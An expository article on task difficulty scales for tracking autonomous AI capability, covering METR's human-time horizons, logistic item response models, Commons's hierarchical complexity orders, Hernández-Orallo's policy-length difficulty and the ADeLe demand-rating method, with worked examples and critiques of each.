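# Task difficulty scales for tracking autonomous AI capability

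## What a difficulty scale measures

A task difficulty scale orders tasks from easy to hard, usually with a number for each task. Psychologists and educators have tested people with such scales for about a century. Researchers now use them to measure how capable an AI system is, by finding how far up the scale it still succeeds, and how fast AI is improving, by placing systems from different years on the same scale. Both questions have become pressing since AI systems began to do long tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program, without step-by-step guidance.

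The answers already influence public debate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the best-known chart of AI progress, which the research non-profit METR built from software tasks. They credit the chart with helping to win support for a slowdown in AI development, and presume that it has also shaped expectations about the returns on AI investment.

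Evaluators can order tasks by their structure, as the psychologist Michael Commons and colleagues did with hierarchical complexity. They can also estimate difficulty from records of who passes and who fails, using item response theory, a branch of statistics that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch helped develop. Or they can measure how long skilled people take to complete each task, as Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR did in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

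### Tasks, systems and benchmarks

An evaluation task consists of instructions, a place to submit the solution, and a scorer, often a small program, that judges success or failure. For example, a short task might be "Write a function that prints all the divisors of a given number", and its scorer would run the function on several numbers and check the output. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also requires a long task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

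An AI system is a language model together with the tools it can use and the software that runs it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, calls this software the harness and points out that a test of an "agent" tests the harness and the language model together. Changing the harness can therefore change the result even if the language model stays the same.

A system does a task autonomously when it works from the instructions to the end without human help. Its results vary between attempts, so METR runs each system six times on each task, with limits on time and on how much text it may process. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a system built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with how long a system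 works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored by a common procedure, and its main result is usually the percentage of tasks that a system passes. That percentage is reliable only if the tasks are sound. When a leading system fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic's engineers advise checking the task first, because a broken task is the most likely cause. They also describe a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

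### Difficulty and complexity

A task's difficulty is how unlikely a given kind of solver is to succeed at it, so it may differ between people and AI systems. Complexity is a property of the task's own structure and does not depend on who attempts it. For example, calculating 2³ + 3² − 2 × 3 takes four kinds of operation (powers, addition, subtraction and multiplication) whether the solver is a child, an accountant or a computer, but their chances of getting the correct answer, 11, differ.

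In *Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems*, Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák distinguish complexity from difficulty by the data used to measure each. Complexity measures are based only on the description of the task, including its length, the number of concepts in its solution and the depth to which one step depends on another, while difficulty measures are based only on records of performance, chiefly the failure rate and the time solvers take. Either can mislead a teacher who wants to order exercises from easy to hard. Sorting by complexity may put an exercise near the start because it uses few and simple programming concepts, even though it takes a lot of thought to solve. An exercise on advanced concepts may also end up near the start if the teacher sorts by difficulty, because its layout makes the answer easy to guess.

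Under this division, human time measures difficulty, specifically for people. It suits problem-solving better than a failure rate does, because a person who has not finished a puzzle would often finish it with more time. Complexity has the advantage that an evaluator can assess it before anyone has attempted the task. Hernández-Orallo (2026) argues in *Artificiality's First Exam* that the central weakness of scales that depend on a population of solvers is that they cannot place a task nobody has yet solved.

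### The logistic curve

To connect difficulty with success, evaluators need a rule that turns a system's ability and a task's difficulty into a probability. Ability is the number that a scale gives a system, on the same line as the difficulties of the tasks. The simplest rule in common use is the logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here P is the probability of success and e is a constant, about 2.718. P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, P is 50%. A system whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two units and 95% at three. At one, two and three units below, it succeeds 27%, 12% and 5% of the time. The curve flattens towards both ends and never reaches 0% or 100%.

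The following table applies the formula to three imaginary systems and four tasks, using only invented numbers. "Layers" roughly measures a task's structure by counting the levels of steps that build on the results of other steps.

| Task | Layers | Human time | Difficulty for AI | System A (ability 0) | System B (ability 1) | System C (ability 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function that prints divisors | 3 | 10 minutes | −1 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
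| Translate a ten-page contract | 2 | 5 hours | 0 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| Recolour a chart using the mouse | 1 | 2 minutes | 2 | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| Trace a fault between two programs | 4 | 3 hours | 3 | 5% | 12% | 50% |

In practice, nobody knows the abilities and difficulties in advance. Evaluators estimate them by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Counting failures is not enough because it also matters how capable the failing systems were, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose only System A had attempted the translation and only System C had attempted the fault. Both tasks would show a failure rate of 50%, although their difficulties are three units apart.

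The same arithmetic is why a percentage on one benchmark cannot be compared with a percentage on another. Suppose an easy benchmark consists of the function and the translation, and a hard one consists of the chart and the fault. If System A averages 62% on the easy benchmark and System C averages 62% on the hard one, a reader who sees only the scores would call the systems equal, even though System C's tasks were harder.

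Even a comparison on a single benchmark depends on its mix of tasks. System C leads System B by 16 percentage points on the easy pair and by 42 on the hard pair, though neither system has changed. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the tasks in 25 widely used benchmarks and found that the mix is often uneven. In ten of them, spreading the tasks evenly would mean moving them by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range. An even spread is only a neutral default, and a benchmark for expert work may well need more hard tasks. A benchmark may also have no tasks in some part of the difficulty range. A system can then improve throughout that part, and its score may not change however many times evaluators repeat the test.

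Percentage scores also have different floors and ceilings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that random guessing earns 25% on questions with four options, and that errors in the answer key can keep a perfect system below 100%. Their remedy, developed at the research organisation Epoch AI, is to link benchmarks using the systems that have been tested on several of them.

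### "Harder" and "twice as hard"

Scales differ in how much information their numbers carry. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to the numbers leave them just as useful. On an ordinal scale only the order counts, so the numbers can be changed in any way that preserves it. The standard example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Diamond is one step above corundum (9), and corundum is one step above topaz (8). But when mineralogists measure how much material a standard scratch removes, they find that diamond is about 140 times as hard as corundum, while corundum is less than six times as hard as topaz.

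On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between values represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero point is a convention. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is therefore not twice as hot as one at 30 (*Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). "Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, such as a scale of length, mass or duration.

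The type of scale limits what an evaluator can claim about AI progress. With an ordinal scale, an evaluator can report that this year's best system passes harder tasks than last year's. Reporting that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, because the evaluator must compare the sizes of two gains. Reporting that one system is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

Abilities from the logistic curve do not meet that last standard. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty in the table leaves every percentage the same, but System C's ability is no longer three times System B's, because 3 and 1 become 13 and 11. Ho and colleagues had to choose a scale for their own data, so they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of zero and a fixed slope. They acknowledge that GPT-5's resulting ability of about 2.6 means little by itself.

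Researchers disagree about whether the curve gives even an interval scale. The argument in favour is that a one-unit gap between two systems multiplies the odds of success (passes per failure) by e on every task, whether it is the translation or the fault, so the comparison does not depend on which task they attempt. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, treat this independence as the main attraction of Rasch's approach. The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued the opposite. In Hernández-Orallo's summary of his argument, the scale can be stretched in any way that preserves order, and the new version fits the data equally well once the formula is adjusted to match.

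The table supports Lord's point. If we replace each ability and difficulty x with e^x and compute P as ability / (ability + difficulty), every percentage in the table stays the same. But the three abilities become 1, 2.7 and 20, so the gap between B and C goes from twice the gap between A and B to about ten times that gap. No test result could be evidence for one version over the other. A statement such as "AI gained twice as much ability this year as last" therefore depends partly on the choice of formula, unless the evaluator ties the scale to an outside unit.

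Hours are an obvious candidate for that unit because six hours is twice three hours, but a six-hour task is not necessarily twice as difficult as a three-hour task, for people or for AI. Nguyen and Fithian studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A system therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to get from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks than from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length.

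### One set of tasks, several orders

Each kind of scale orders the four tasks in the table differently. From easiest to hardest, the order by structure is chart, translation, function, fault. By human time, it is chart, function, fault, translation. The translation comes last because a person has to work through ten pages. By AI pass rates, the function is easiest, and the chart, which takes a person two minutes, is harder than the translation, which takes a person five hours.

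Such conflicts occur in real data. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that the tasks AI systems could manage, measured by how long they take humans, were 40 to 100 times shorter for work on a visual computer screen than for software and research, partly because the systems perceived images poorly. The same note mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI system's success rate. This is weaker evidence because price is only a stand-in for hours of work. The note gives no explanation for the lack of correlation.

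Since the orders conflict, evaluators have to choose between them by how well each one helps track autonomous AI. One test is whether human and AI difficulty agree. A scale in human hours works only if AI systems fail more often at tasks that take people longer. A second test is whether a system's place on the scale predicts its success on tasks that were not used to build the scale. Evaluators concerned with safety also need a warning, in the form of a visible rise on the scale before a system can do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks unaided.

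The remaining tests concern how a scale becomes less useful over time, through saturation or contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems pass nearly every task, so it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly, as when Anthropic's engineers saw scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, climb from 40% to over 80% in a year. A benchmark is contaminated when a system has seen its tasks or answers, in training or during the test. The system then passes tasks above its real ability, and an evaluator who fits the logistic curve to its results will rate the system too high, the tasks too easy, or both.

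## Scales based on hierarchical complexity

Contamination cannot change a task's position on a scale based on task structure, because such a scale does not use results. The most fully developed scale of this kind is the Model of Hierarchical Complexity, which Michael Commons and colleagues have worked on since the 1980s to describe how thinking develops from infancy to adulthood. It grew out of the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children pass through a fixed series of stages, which he explained by structures in the child's mind. *Hierarchical Complexity of Tasks Shows the Existence of Developmental Stages* (Commons et al., 1998) instead gave each task an order of hierarchical complexity, a whole number that depends on how the task organises simpler actions. A person's stage is the highest order of task they complete.

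### What raises a task's order

*Organizing Components into Combinations* (Commons and Richards, 2002) sets out three conditions for an action to rank one order above other actions. Its definition must refer to the lower-order actions. It must organise them by specifying how they fit together. The organisation must also be non-arbitrary, so that the task fails if the solver combines them differently.

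The last condition rules out mere sequences. Washing the dishes and then taking out the rubbish has no higher order than either chore alone, because people could just as well do them the other way round. Multiplication likewise has the same order as addition. Its definition refers to addition, since 3 × 4 means 4 + 4 + 4, but the solver can add the fours in any sequence.

Commons, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders*, turn this into two rules. If h(a) is the order of action a, and a ∘ b is the combination of a and b, then:

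h(a ∘ b) = the larger of h(a) and h(b), if the sequence makes no difference

h(a ∘ b) = h(a) + 1, if h(a) = h(b) and the sequence does make a difference

Combining two actions of different orders does not produce an action a full order higher.

Commons calls this layering vertical complexity, to distinguish it from horizontal complexity, which is the amount of information in a task, measured in yes-or-no questions, or bits. Reporting how two coins landed takes two bits. Adding up fifty numbers has more horizontal complexity than adding up five, but the same order. The distinction matters for tracking autonomous AI because much of what makes a job long for a person is horizontal. Translating a ten-page contract, for example, takes longer than translating one of its pages but has roughly the same order.

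### The list of orders

Sources differ on the number of orders. Commons (2007), in *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, gives fourteen but lists fifteen, from 0 to 14, probably because the count leaves out order 0. Commons and Richards list the same fifteen. The 2014 paper adds one at the top, making sixteen. *Development of Behavioral Stages in Animals* allows for still higher orders in theory. The examples below come mostly from Commons's descriptions.

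| Order | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculatory | A computer runs a program that a person wrote |
| 1 | Sensory and motor | An infant moves its head or limbs in response to a stimulus |
| 2 | Circular sensory-motor | A hungry baby reaches for the breast |
| 3 | Sensory-motor | A child responds correctly to members of a class of objects |
| 4 | Nominal | A child uses a single word as a command |
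| 5 | Sentential | A child chains words together |
| 6 | Preoperational | A child counts objects or tells a story |
| 7 | Primary | Adding, or multiplying |
| 8 | Concrete | Long division; planning a deal with someone |
| 9 | Abstract | Making a claim about all, some or none of a class |
| 10 | Formal | Solving an equation with one unknown |
| 11 | Systematic | Working out how several variables act together |
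| 12 | Metasystematic | Comparing whole systems, for example for consistency |
| 13 | Paradigmatic | Fitting such comparisons together into a new paradigm |
| 14 | Cross-paradigmatic | Founding a new field by combining paradigms |
| 15 | Meta-crossparadigmatic | The 2014 paper gives only the name |

In Commons's account, Piaget's last stage, formal operations, corresponds to orders 9 to 11, and few people perform above it. Most tasks in today's tests of autonomous AI would probably fall between orders 8 and 12.

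### From addition to comparing systems

Arithmetic shows how the orders build on one another. At order 7, a solver can add 4 and 1, or multiply 3 by 4. The calculation 3 × (4 + 1) is at order 8 because it uses both operations and the rules of arithmetic determine how they combine. The solver can add first and then multiply, or use the distributive law to get 3 × 4 + 3 × 1. Both methods give 15, whereas multiplying 3 by 4 and then adding 1 gives 13, which is wrong.

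Stating the distributive law itself, a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c for all numbers, fits order 9. The letters are variables, and the statement covers every calculation of the order 8 kind. It is also non-arbitrary, because changing the right-hand side to a × b + c would make it false.

At order 10, the solver uses general statements of that kind to find an unknown. To solve 3 × (x + 1) = 15, the solver relies on the fact that dividing both sides of an equation by the same number, or subtracting the same number from both, keeps them equal. Dividing by 3 and then subtracting 1 gives the correct answer, x = 4, whereas subtracting 1 from 15 and then dividing by 3 gives a wrong one.

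Solving for two unknowns is an order 11 task because the solver has to coordinate several relationships. The equations x + y = 7 and 3x − y = 5 each have infinitely many solutions. The solver has to use one equation to eliminate an unknown from the other to find the single pair that satisfies both, x = 3 and y = 4.

At order 12, the solver compares whole systems of equations. The pair above has exactly one solution. The pair x + y = 7 and x + y = 8 has none, because the equations contradict each other, and the pair x + y = 7 and 2x + 2y = 14 has infinitely many, because the two equations are equivalent. Explaining why the three cases differ takes more than solving any one of them, because the solver has to treat each system as an object with its own properties. Commons lists consistency as one such property at this order.

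### Why fix the order in advance?

The model's main attraction is that it needs no test-takers, so it can assign an order even to a task nobody has solved. The scale also stays fixed as solvers improve. If this year's best system completes order 12 tasks in an area where last year's best completed only order 11 tasks, the difference must come from the systems or the choice of tasks rather than a change in the scale.

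The range is also unusually wide because the conditions do not mention subject matter. In principle, the same orders apply to mathematics, moral reasoning and office politics, and to animals and machines as well as people. The scoring manual by Commons, Miller and colleagues (2005), *Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS)*, is subtitled "How to Score Anything".

These scales are of little use unless higher-order tasks are harder in practice, so researchers have tested whether a task's order predicts its difficulty.

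### Tests on people

Experiments usually compare a task's order with its difficulty estimated by the Rasch model, which fits a logistic curve to a table of right and wrong answers. Commons reports that a 1997 study of this kind found a correlation of .92 between task order and people's performance, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

The 2014 paper describes a later test in more detail. Its 113 volunteers, recruited through internet mailing lists, were aged 18 to 70, with education ranging from high school to a doctorate. They answered about a hundred questions about laundry, at orders 7 to 11. Each question showed the results of earlier washes and asked whether a stained cloth would come out clean in a new one.

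Tasks at order 7 had only one ingredient, and an earlier wash gave the answer. Tasks at order 8 had several ingredients, but participants could still find a matching wash. At order 9, they had to work out which of two ingredients mattered, and at order 10, which of four. At order 11, the outcome depended on two ingredients together, such as the type of bleach and the water temperature.

Order and estimated difficulty correlated at .983, and every question was at least as hard as every question of a lower order. Difficulties ranged from −4.56 to 3.94, so by the logistic curve a person with an ability of 0 would have a 99% chance of answering the easiest question correctly and a 2% chance of answering the hardest. Neighbouring questions within an order differed in difficulty by less than 0.1 on average, while the hardest question of one order and the easiest of the next differed by about 0.66.

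Commons and colleagues also argue that the orders are equally spaced, so that each step up adds the same amount of difficulty. Their statistical tests found no significant departure from equal spacing, though they acknowledge that this does not prove it. They call the scale an equally spaced ordinal scale, but in Stevens's terms equal spacing would make it an interval scale. Lord's objection that the spacing depends on the choice of curve would then apply.

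The correlation is less impressive than it looks. The hundred questions were variations on five designs, so the study mainly shows that five kinds of laundry puzzle came out in the predicted order. All participants also saw the questions in order from easy to hard, and blanks counted as wrong, so anyone who gave up partway made the later, higher-order questions look harder than they were.

Horizontal complexity also rose with the order, from two washes with one ingredient at order 7 to six washes with four ingredients at order 10. The step from order 10 to order 11 is a cleaner test of the order's effect, because both orders used four types of ingredient. An earlier statistical analysis of laundry, balance-beam, algebra and infinity problems, which the 2014 paper summarises, found that the number of calculations added little once the order was known. It added 2.5 percentage points of explained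 variation for the balance beam and 1.3 for algebra.

Outside such puzzles, theoretical complexity can predict difficulty very poorly. *Theoretical Complexity vs. Rasch Item Difficulty in Reading Tests* compared the Rasch difficulty of test questions with the difficulty predicted by theories of reading, and found a rank correlation of only 0.23 on one form of the test and a similar figure on the other. The suggested explanation is that a question can be more or less complex than the concept it tests, as when a confusing question tests an easy concept. The theories were not Commons's, but this explanation would apply to any scale based on structure.

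### Scoring real tasks

The researchers designed the laundry questions to have known orders of complexity, but an evaluator has to work out the order of a real task. To score "trace a fault between two programs", the evaluator has to divide the work into actions, keep dividing those until only elementary actions remain, and count the layers. Two evaluators could divide the same work differently and arrive at different orders.

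Supporters can point to the manual and to trained scorers, four of whom agreed in the 2014 paper on the orders of several tasks from memory and perception experiments. But agreement only shows that the scorers apply the rules in the same way, and some of their results are hard to accept. For example, they placed recognising words from a list seen earlier at order 8, the same order as long division.

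The same scorings also weaken the claim that order depends only on the task. Telling two letters apart is order 3 for a pigeon and order 6 for a person, because letters are only shapes to the pigeon but have meaning for the person. Commons and colleagues could reply that matching shapes and processing symbols are two different tasks that use the same display. That would preserve the claim, but an evaluator would then need to know how a solver approaches a task before scoring it, which is often unknown for an AI system.

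Many tasks can also be solved by a simpler method. Commons concedes that a person can get 3 × (4 + 1) right just by adding, but defends the higher order by arguing that people who can both add and multiply have more mental freedom. Likewise, a solver can find x = 4 in the equation above by trying 1, 2, 3 and 4, using only order 8 calculations. A correct answer therefore shows that the solver performed at a given order only if lower-order methods would have failed. Test designers can try to ensure this, for example by choosing equations whose solutions are hard to guess, but they must do so separately for every task.

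### Too few levels?

Only a handful of the sixteen orders are useful for measuring capable AI. If most professional tasks fall between orders 10 and 12, a chart of progress would have about three steps. A system could go from fixing small bugs to building a complete program and might still stay at order 11.

Commons and Richards consider the jumps between orders a real feature of development, not a flaw in the scale. A solver either coordinates the lower-order actions correctly or does not. But they recognise a transition period in which a person succeeds at the next order only some of the time, and they count performance as consolidated at a 95% success rate. Evaluators could similarly report a system's pass rate at each order. This would make the measurement finer, but the added detail would depend on which tasks the evaluator chose at each order.

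### AI systems and uneven ability

AI systems pose a more basic problem, because they can pass high-order tasks while failing low-order ones. For example, METR reported in its note on method that systems could handle only far shorter tasks on a visual computer screen than in software and research. Finding and clicking a button would probably rank low on Commons's scale, since infants learn to look, reach and grasp at orders 1 and 2. Designing a study would rank much higher.

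The model partly allows for this. Commons expects a person's stage to differ from one area to another and considers such unevenness normal. The model requires low-order tasks to be mastered first only when they are components of the high-order task. A system that can do algebra but cannot find a button therefore does not contradict the model, but one that reliably solved equations by algebra and could not add would. Because ability can be uneven, a single order is a poor measure of a system's overall ability. If a system reaches order 12 in mathematics, an evaluator still has to test it separately on computer networks, laboratory work or negotiation.

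Under the usual rule, which comes from Commons, a participant's stage is the highest order of task they complete at least once. This adds to the problem for AI, because evaluators can run a system hundreds of times on the same task, and a single lucky success would set its stage. To use the scale for AI, evaluators would need to require a minimum success rate instead.

It is also unclear where AI systems fall on the scale. The model puts a computer running a program at order 0, because the computer does exactly what the programmer wrote, with no flexibility. That description fits a payroll program well, but it predates systems like language models, which also run on ordinary code but get their abilities mostly from training, without a programmer writing out their answers. Commons and colleagues do allow that computers can perform actions, so a language model could in principle perform at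 higher orders.

No published study appears to have ranked tasks by Commons's orders and tested modern AI systems on them. Commons has proposed stacking neural networks in layers to imitate the orders, but that is a theoretical model of development, not a measurement of existing systems.

The closest experiment to testing Commons's model on AI used a different hierarchy. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2024) proposed levels of understanding for algorithms (step-by-step procedures, such as sorting a list). They checked the levels on undergraduate and graduate students, then applied them to several generations of GPT, and found both similarities and differences between the systems and the students. This shows that a hierarchy can be applied to both people and AI within one narrow subject. The laundry study's correlation of .983 is not evidence that Commons's model works for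 AI, because it describes people.

### The simplest acceptable policy

José Hernández-Orallo took a different route to a scale that needs no test-takers, by way of the theory of computation. It began in the late 1990s with C-tests, in which the solver continues a series of letters. The series a, c, e, g follows a simple rule: skip one letter each time. In a, b, d, g, k, the gap grows by one at every step, so a program that produces it needs an extra instruction. Hernández-Orallo measured the complexity of each series with a formula from the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

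complexity = the smallest value of [length + log₂(time)] among all programs that produce the series

Length is measured in bits, and time is the number of steps the program runs. Without the time term, a very short program that took centuries to finish would make a series look simple.

Hernández-Orallo later extended the idea from letter series to tasks in general, notably in *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). A policy, in this setting, is a complete rule for what to do in each situation that the task may present. The difficulty of a task is the length of the simplest policy that does it acceptably well, plus the logarithm of the number of steps that the policy takes:

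difficulty = the smallest value of [length + log₂(steps)] among all acceptable policies

This fixes several weaknesses of hierarchical complexity. Difficulty is measured in bits, which allows many levels instead of a handful, and no scorer has to decide how to divide the task into layers. Because the formula uses the simplest policy, it accounts for shortcuts automatically, and a task that can be solved by adding is not rated as harder because it looks like algebra. The formula also combines both kinds of complexity in one number, since more rules make the policy longer and more computation adds steps. Repetition adds little difficulty. Translating ten similar pages instead of one takes about ten times as many steps with almost the same policy, which adds only log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits.

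To apply the definition, evaluators must also say what counts as success. Suppose the task is forecasting rain in a desert where 95 days in 100 are dry. If 90% accuracy is acceptable, a policy of always predicting "dry" is enough, and the task is trivial. If 99% is required, the simplest acceptable policy might need a model of the atmosphere.

The difficulty is easy to define but very hard to calculate. No general method can find the shortest program that does a job, partly because no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. The time term avoids this problem in principle, because a searcher can try programs in order of length plus log time and abandon each one when it exceeds its limit. If an acceptable policy exists and the searcher can recognise it, the search will eventually find the simplest one. But each extra bit of difficulty roughly doubles the work. A difficulty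 of 20 bits takes about a million steps of search, and 60 bits takes about a billion billion. Even a one-kilobyte script is about 8,000 bits long. For real tasks, evaluators can use any working solution as an upper limit on difficulty, but they usually cannot show that no simpler solution exists.

Program length also depends on the programming language. In a bare language, a policy for translating a contract has to contain the vocabulary and grammar of two human languages. In a language with a built-in translator, the policy could be one line. Changing the language provably alters program length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the task, but that amount can be larger than the differences between tasks that an evaluator wants to measure. The choice of language determines which knowledge the solver is assumed to have already. A bilingual lawyer and a language model can both translate, but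 they differ in much of what else they know, so a scale that suits one may misplace tasks for the other.

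## Scales based on rated cognitive demands

People can judge what kind of work translating a contract requires, even though nobody can calculate the length of the simplest policy for doing it. Hernández-Orallo later helped build a set of scales from such judgements. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each task on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, instead of giving it a single order. A task's rating on one scale is its demand level, and its 18 levels together are its demand profile. The team calls its collection of rated questions ADeLe (annotated demand levels), and the name now usually refers to the whole method. *Nature* published a revised version under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

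### Eighteen scales

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking and language (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
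| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The last two scales, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder or easier without changing the thinking it needs. Atypicality is low when a question resembles many on the internet or in textbooks, so a system may remember the answer. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs. For example, ten simple additions marked as a single question give the solver more chances to slip than one addition, though the arithmetic is no harder. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would fail, which is 75% for a question with four options.

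Each scale has a rubric that describes six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example tasks for each level. In the rubric for attention and scanning, "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" is level 0, because there is nothing to search for. Finding the one blue car among red ones is level 1. A question about who wrote the rules of boxing is level 2 with four answer options, and level 3 with eight options and an unnecessary opening sentence. Level 4 includes finding ten blue suitcases in live video of a busy airport, and level 5+ includes watching four such videos at once for exchanges that last under two seconds.

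Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb to make each level comparable across scales. About one person in 10 should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. They based the rule on education statistics and their own judgement, and did not test people on the questions.

They also argue that the levels form a ratio scale, so that level 6 would be twice as demanding as level 3. This is doubtful because, by their own rule, a thousand times fewer people could answer a level 6 question than a level 3 question, and abilities estimated from a logistic curve do not support such ratios either. Evaluators can safely rely on the order of the levels, but not on the ratios between them.

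### Rating a contract

Suppose an evaluator is rating the task of translating a ten-page contract whose clauses refer to and modify one another. The ratings below are illustrative, but the comparison tasks come from the published rubrics, except in the last row.

| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 3 | The translator has to find every use of a defined term, much like finding each mention of one theorem in a five-page document |
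| Verbal comprehension | 5 | The rubric lists a convoluted legal document with cross-references and nested conditions at this level |
| Verbal expression | 4 | The translation has to follow legal conventions, as does a detailed legal brief |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0 | The translator copies the sums of money without calculating anything |

A plain rental agreement might drop to level 3 for comprehension. Cutting the contract from ten pages to one would mainly reduce its volume. The profile therefore separates length from the other demands, as Commons separates horizontal from vertical complexity.

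### An AI rater

One person needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to rate thousands of questions. For each scale, they gave GPT-4o the rubric and the question and told it to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. It produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

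Five of the co-authors checked a sample of 50 questions per scale. Three of them rated each question independently, then discussed any ratings that differed by two or more levels and settled smaller differences by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. The human raters' agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83.

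However, the index is lenient. Under its standard formula, two raters who differed by exactly one level on every question would still score about 0.83, so an average of 0.86 is compatible with frequent one-level errors, which matter on a six-level scale. The human raters had also helped develop the method, so outsiders might interpret the rubrics differently.

An AI rater could also bias the results, for example by rating a question as easy because it misses what makes the question hard. If GPT-4o did this, it should disagree more with human raters on the questions it answers incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues found almost no such relationship on average (a correlation of −0.06), although correlations on individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. When they replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, a language model from another company, agreement with the human ratings fell only slightly, to 0.83.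 With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell to 0.74.

These checks make it unlikely that the scales reflect one language model's quirks, but some individual ratings are clearly wrong. GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human raters rated it at 0. The checks also provide little evidence about tasks that neither the people nor the language models could do. The human raters reported that some of the hardest questions were beyond their expertise.

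### From ratings to an ability profile

A demand profile describes a task, and a matching ability profile describes an AI system. To build the ability profile, the evaluator runs the system on the rated questions and analyses one scale at a time. At each level of that scale, the evaluator keeps only questions that have no higher rating on any other scale. For example, the medical question below would not count towards a system's quantitative reasoning at level 2, because the system could fail it for lack of medical knowledge. The evaluator then fits a logistic curve to the pass rates, and the system's ability on that scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

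For Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, this procedure left 3,785 questions for knowledge of the natural sciences. Its average score on them was 62%, and its calculated ability was 4.3. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would pull the average below 40%, because the test would consist mostly of hard questions. The pass rate at each level and the ability of 4.3 would not change. An ability profile therefore avoids a major weakness of percentage scores, which is that they depend on the mix of tasks.

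The profile still depends on which questions are available. In the benchmarks, questions that are demanding in one way tend to be demanding in others. For example, ratings for forming concepts correlate strongly with those for logical reasoning and critical thinking, so a low ability on one scale may partly reflect a weakness on another. Estimates above level 5 are also unreliable because they lie beyond the hardest questions. To keep the curves from flattening out, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every system's success falls to zero at level 20, and gave this assumption as much weight as all the real data.

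Of the 15 language models profiled, OpenAI's o1 had the highest overall score. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and modelling other minds, though the last result rests on only about 300 questions.

### What benchmarks demand

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its name or its users suggest. A good test of logical reasoning would include questions at many levels of logical reasoning and keep the other demands low. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks fail one or both conditions. A set of Chinese civil service questions meant to measure logical reasoning also places considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, cover such a narrow range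 that they would miss much of a system's improvement.

In the 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues examined benchmarks that researchers and companies had cited as evidence that AI can or cannot reason. Five of them illustrate the range:

| Benchmark | How others have used it | What the ratings show |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | High scores as evidence of reasoning | Low levels of reasoning and elementary knowledge |
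| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | High scores as evidence of reasoning | Reasoning mostly around level 3, knowledge at the top levels |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed puzzles) | High scores as evidence of complex reasoning | Reasoning at levels 3 and 4, with difficulty added mainly through volume and atypicality |
| OlymMATH Hard (olympiad problems) | Low scores as evidence of weak reasoning | Reasoning mostly at level 4 |
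| USAMO 2025 (six olympiad proofs) | Low scores as evidence of weak reasoning | Reasoning at levels 4 and 5, but also high volume and knowledge |

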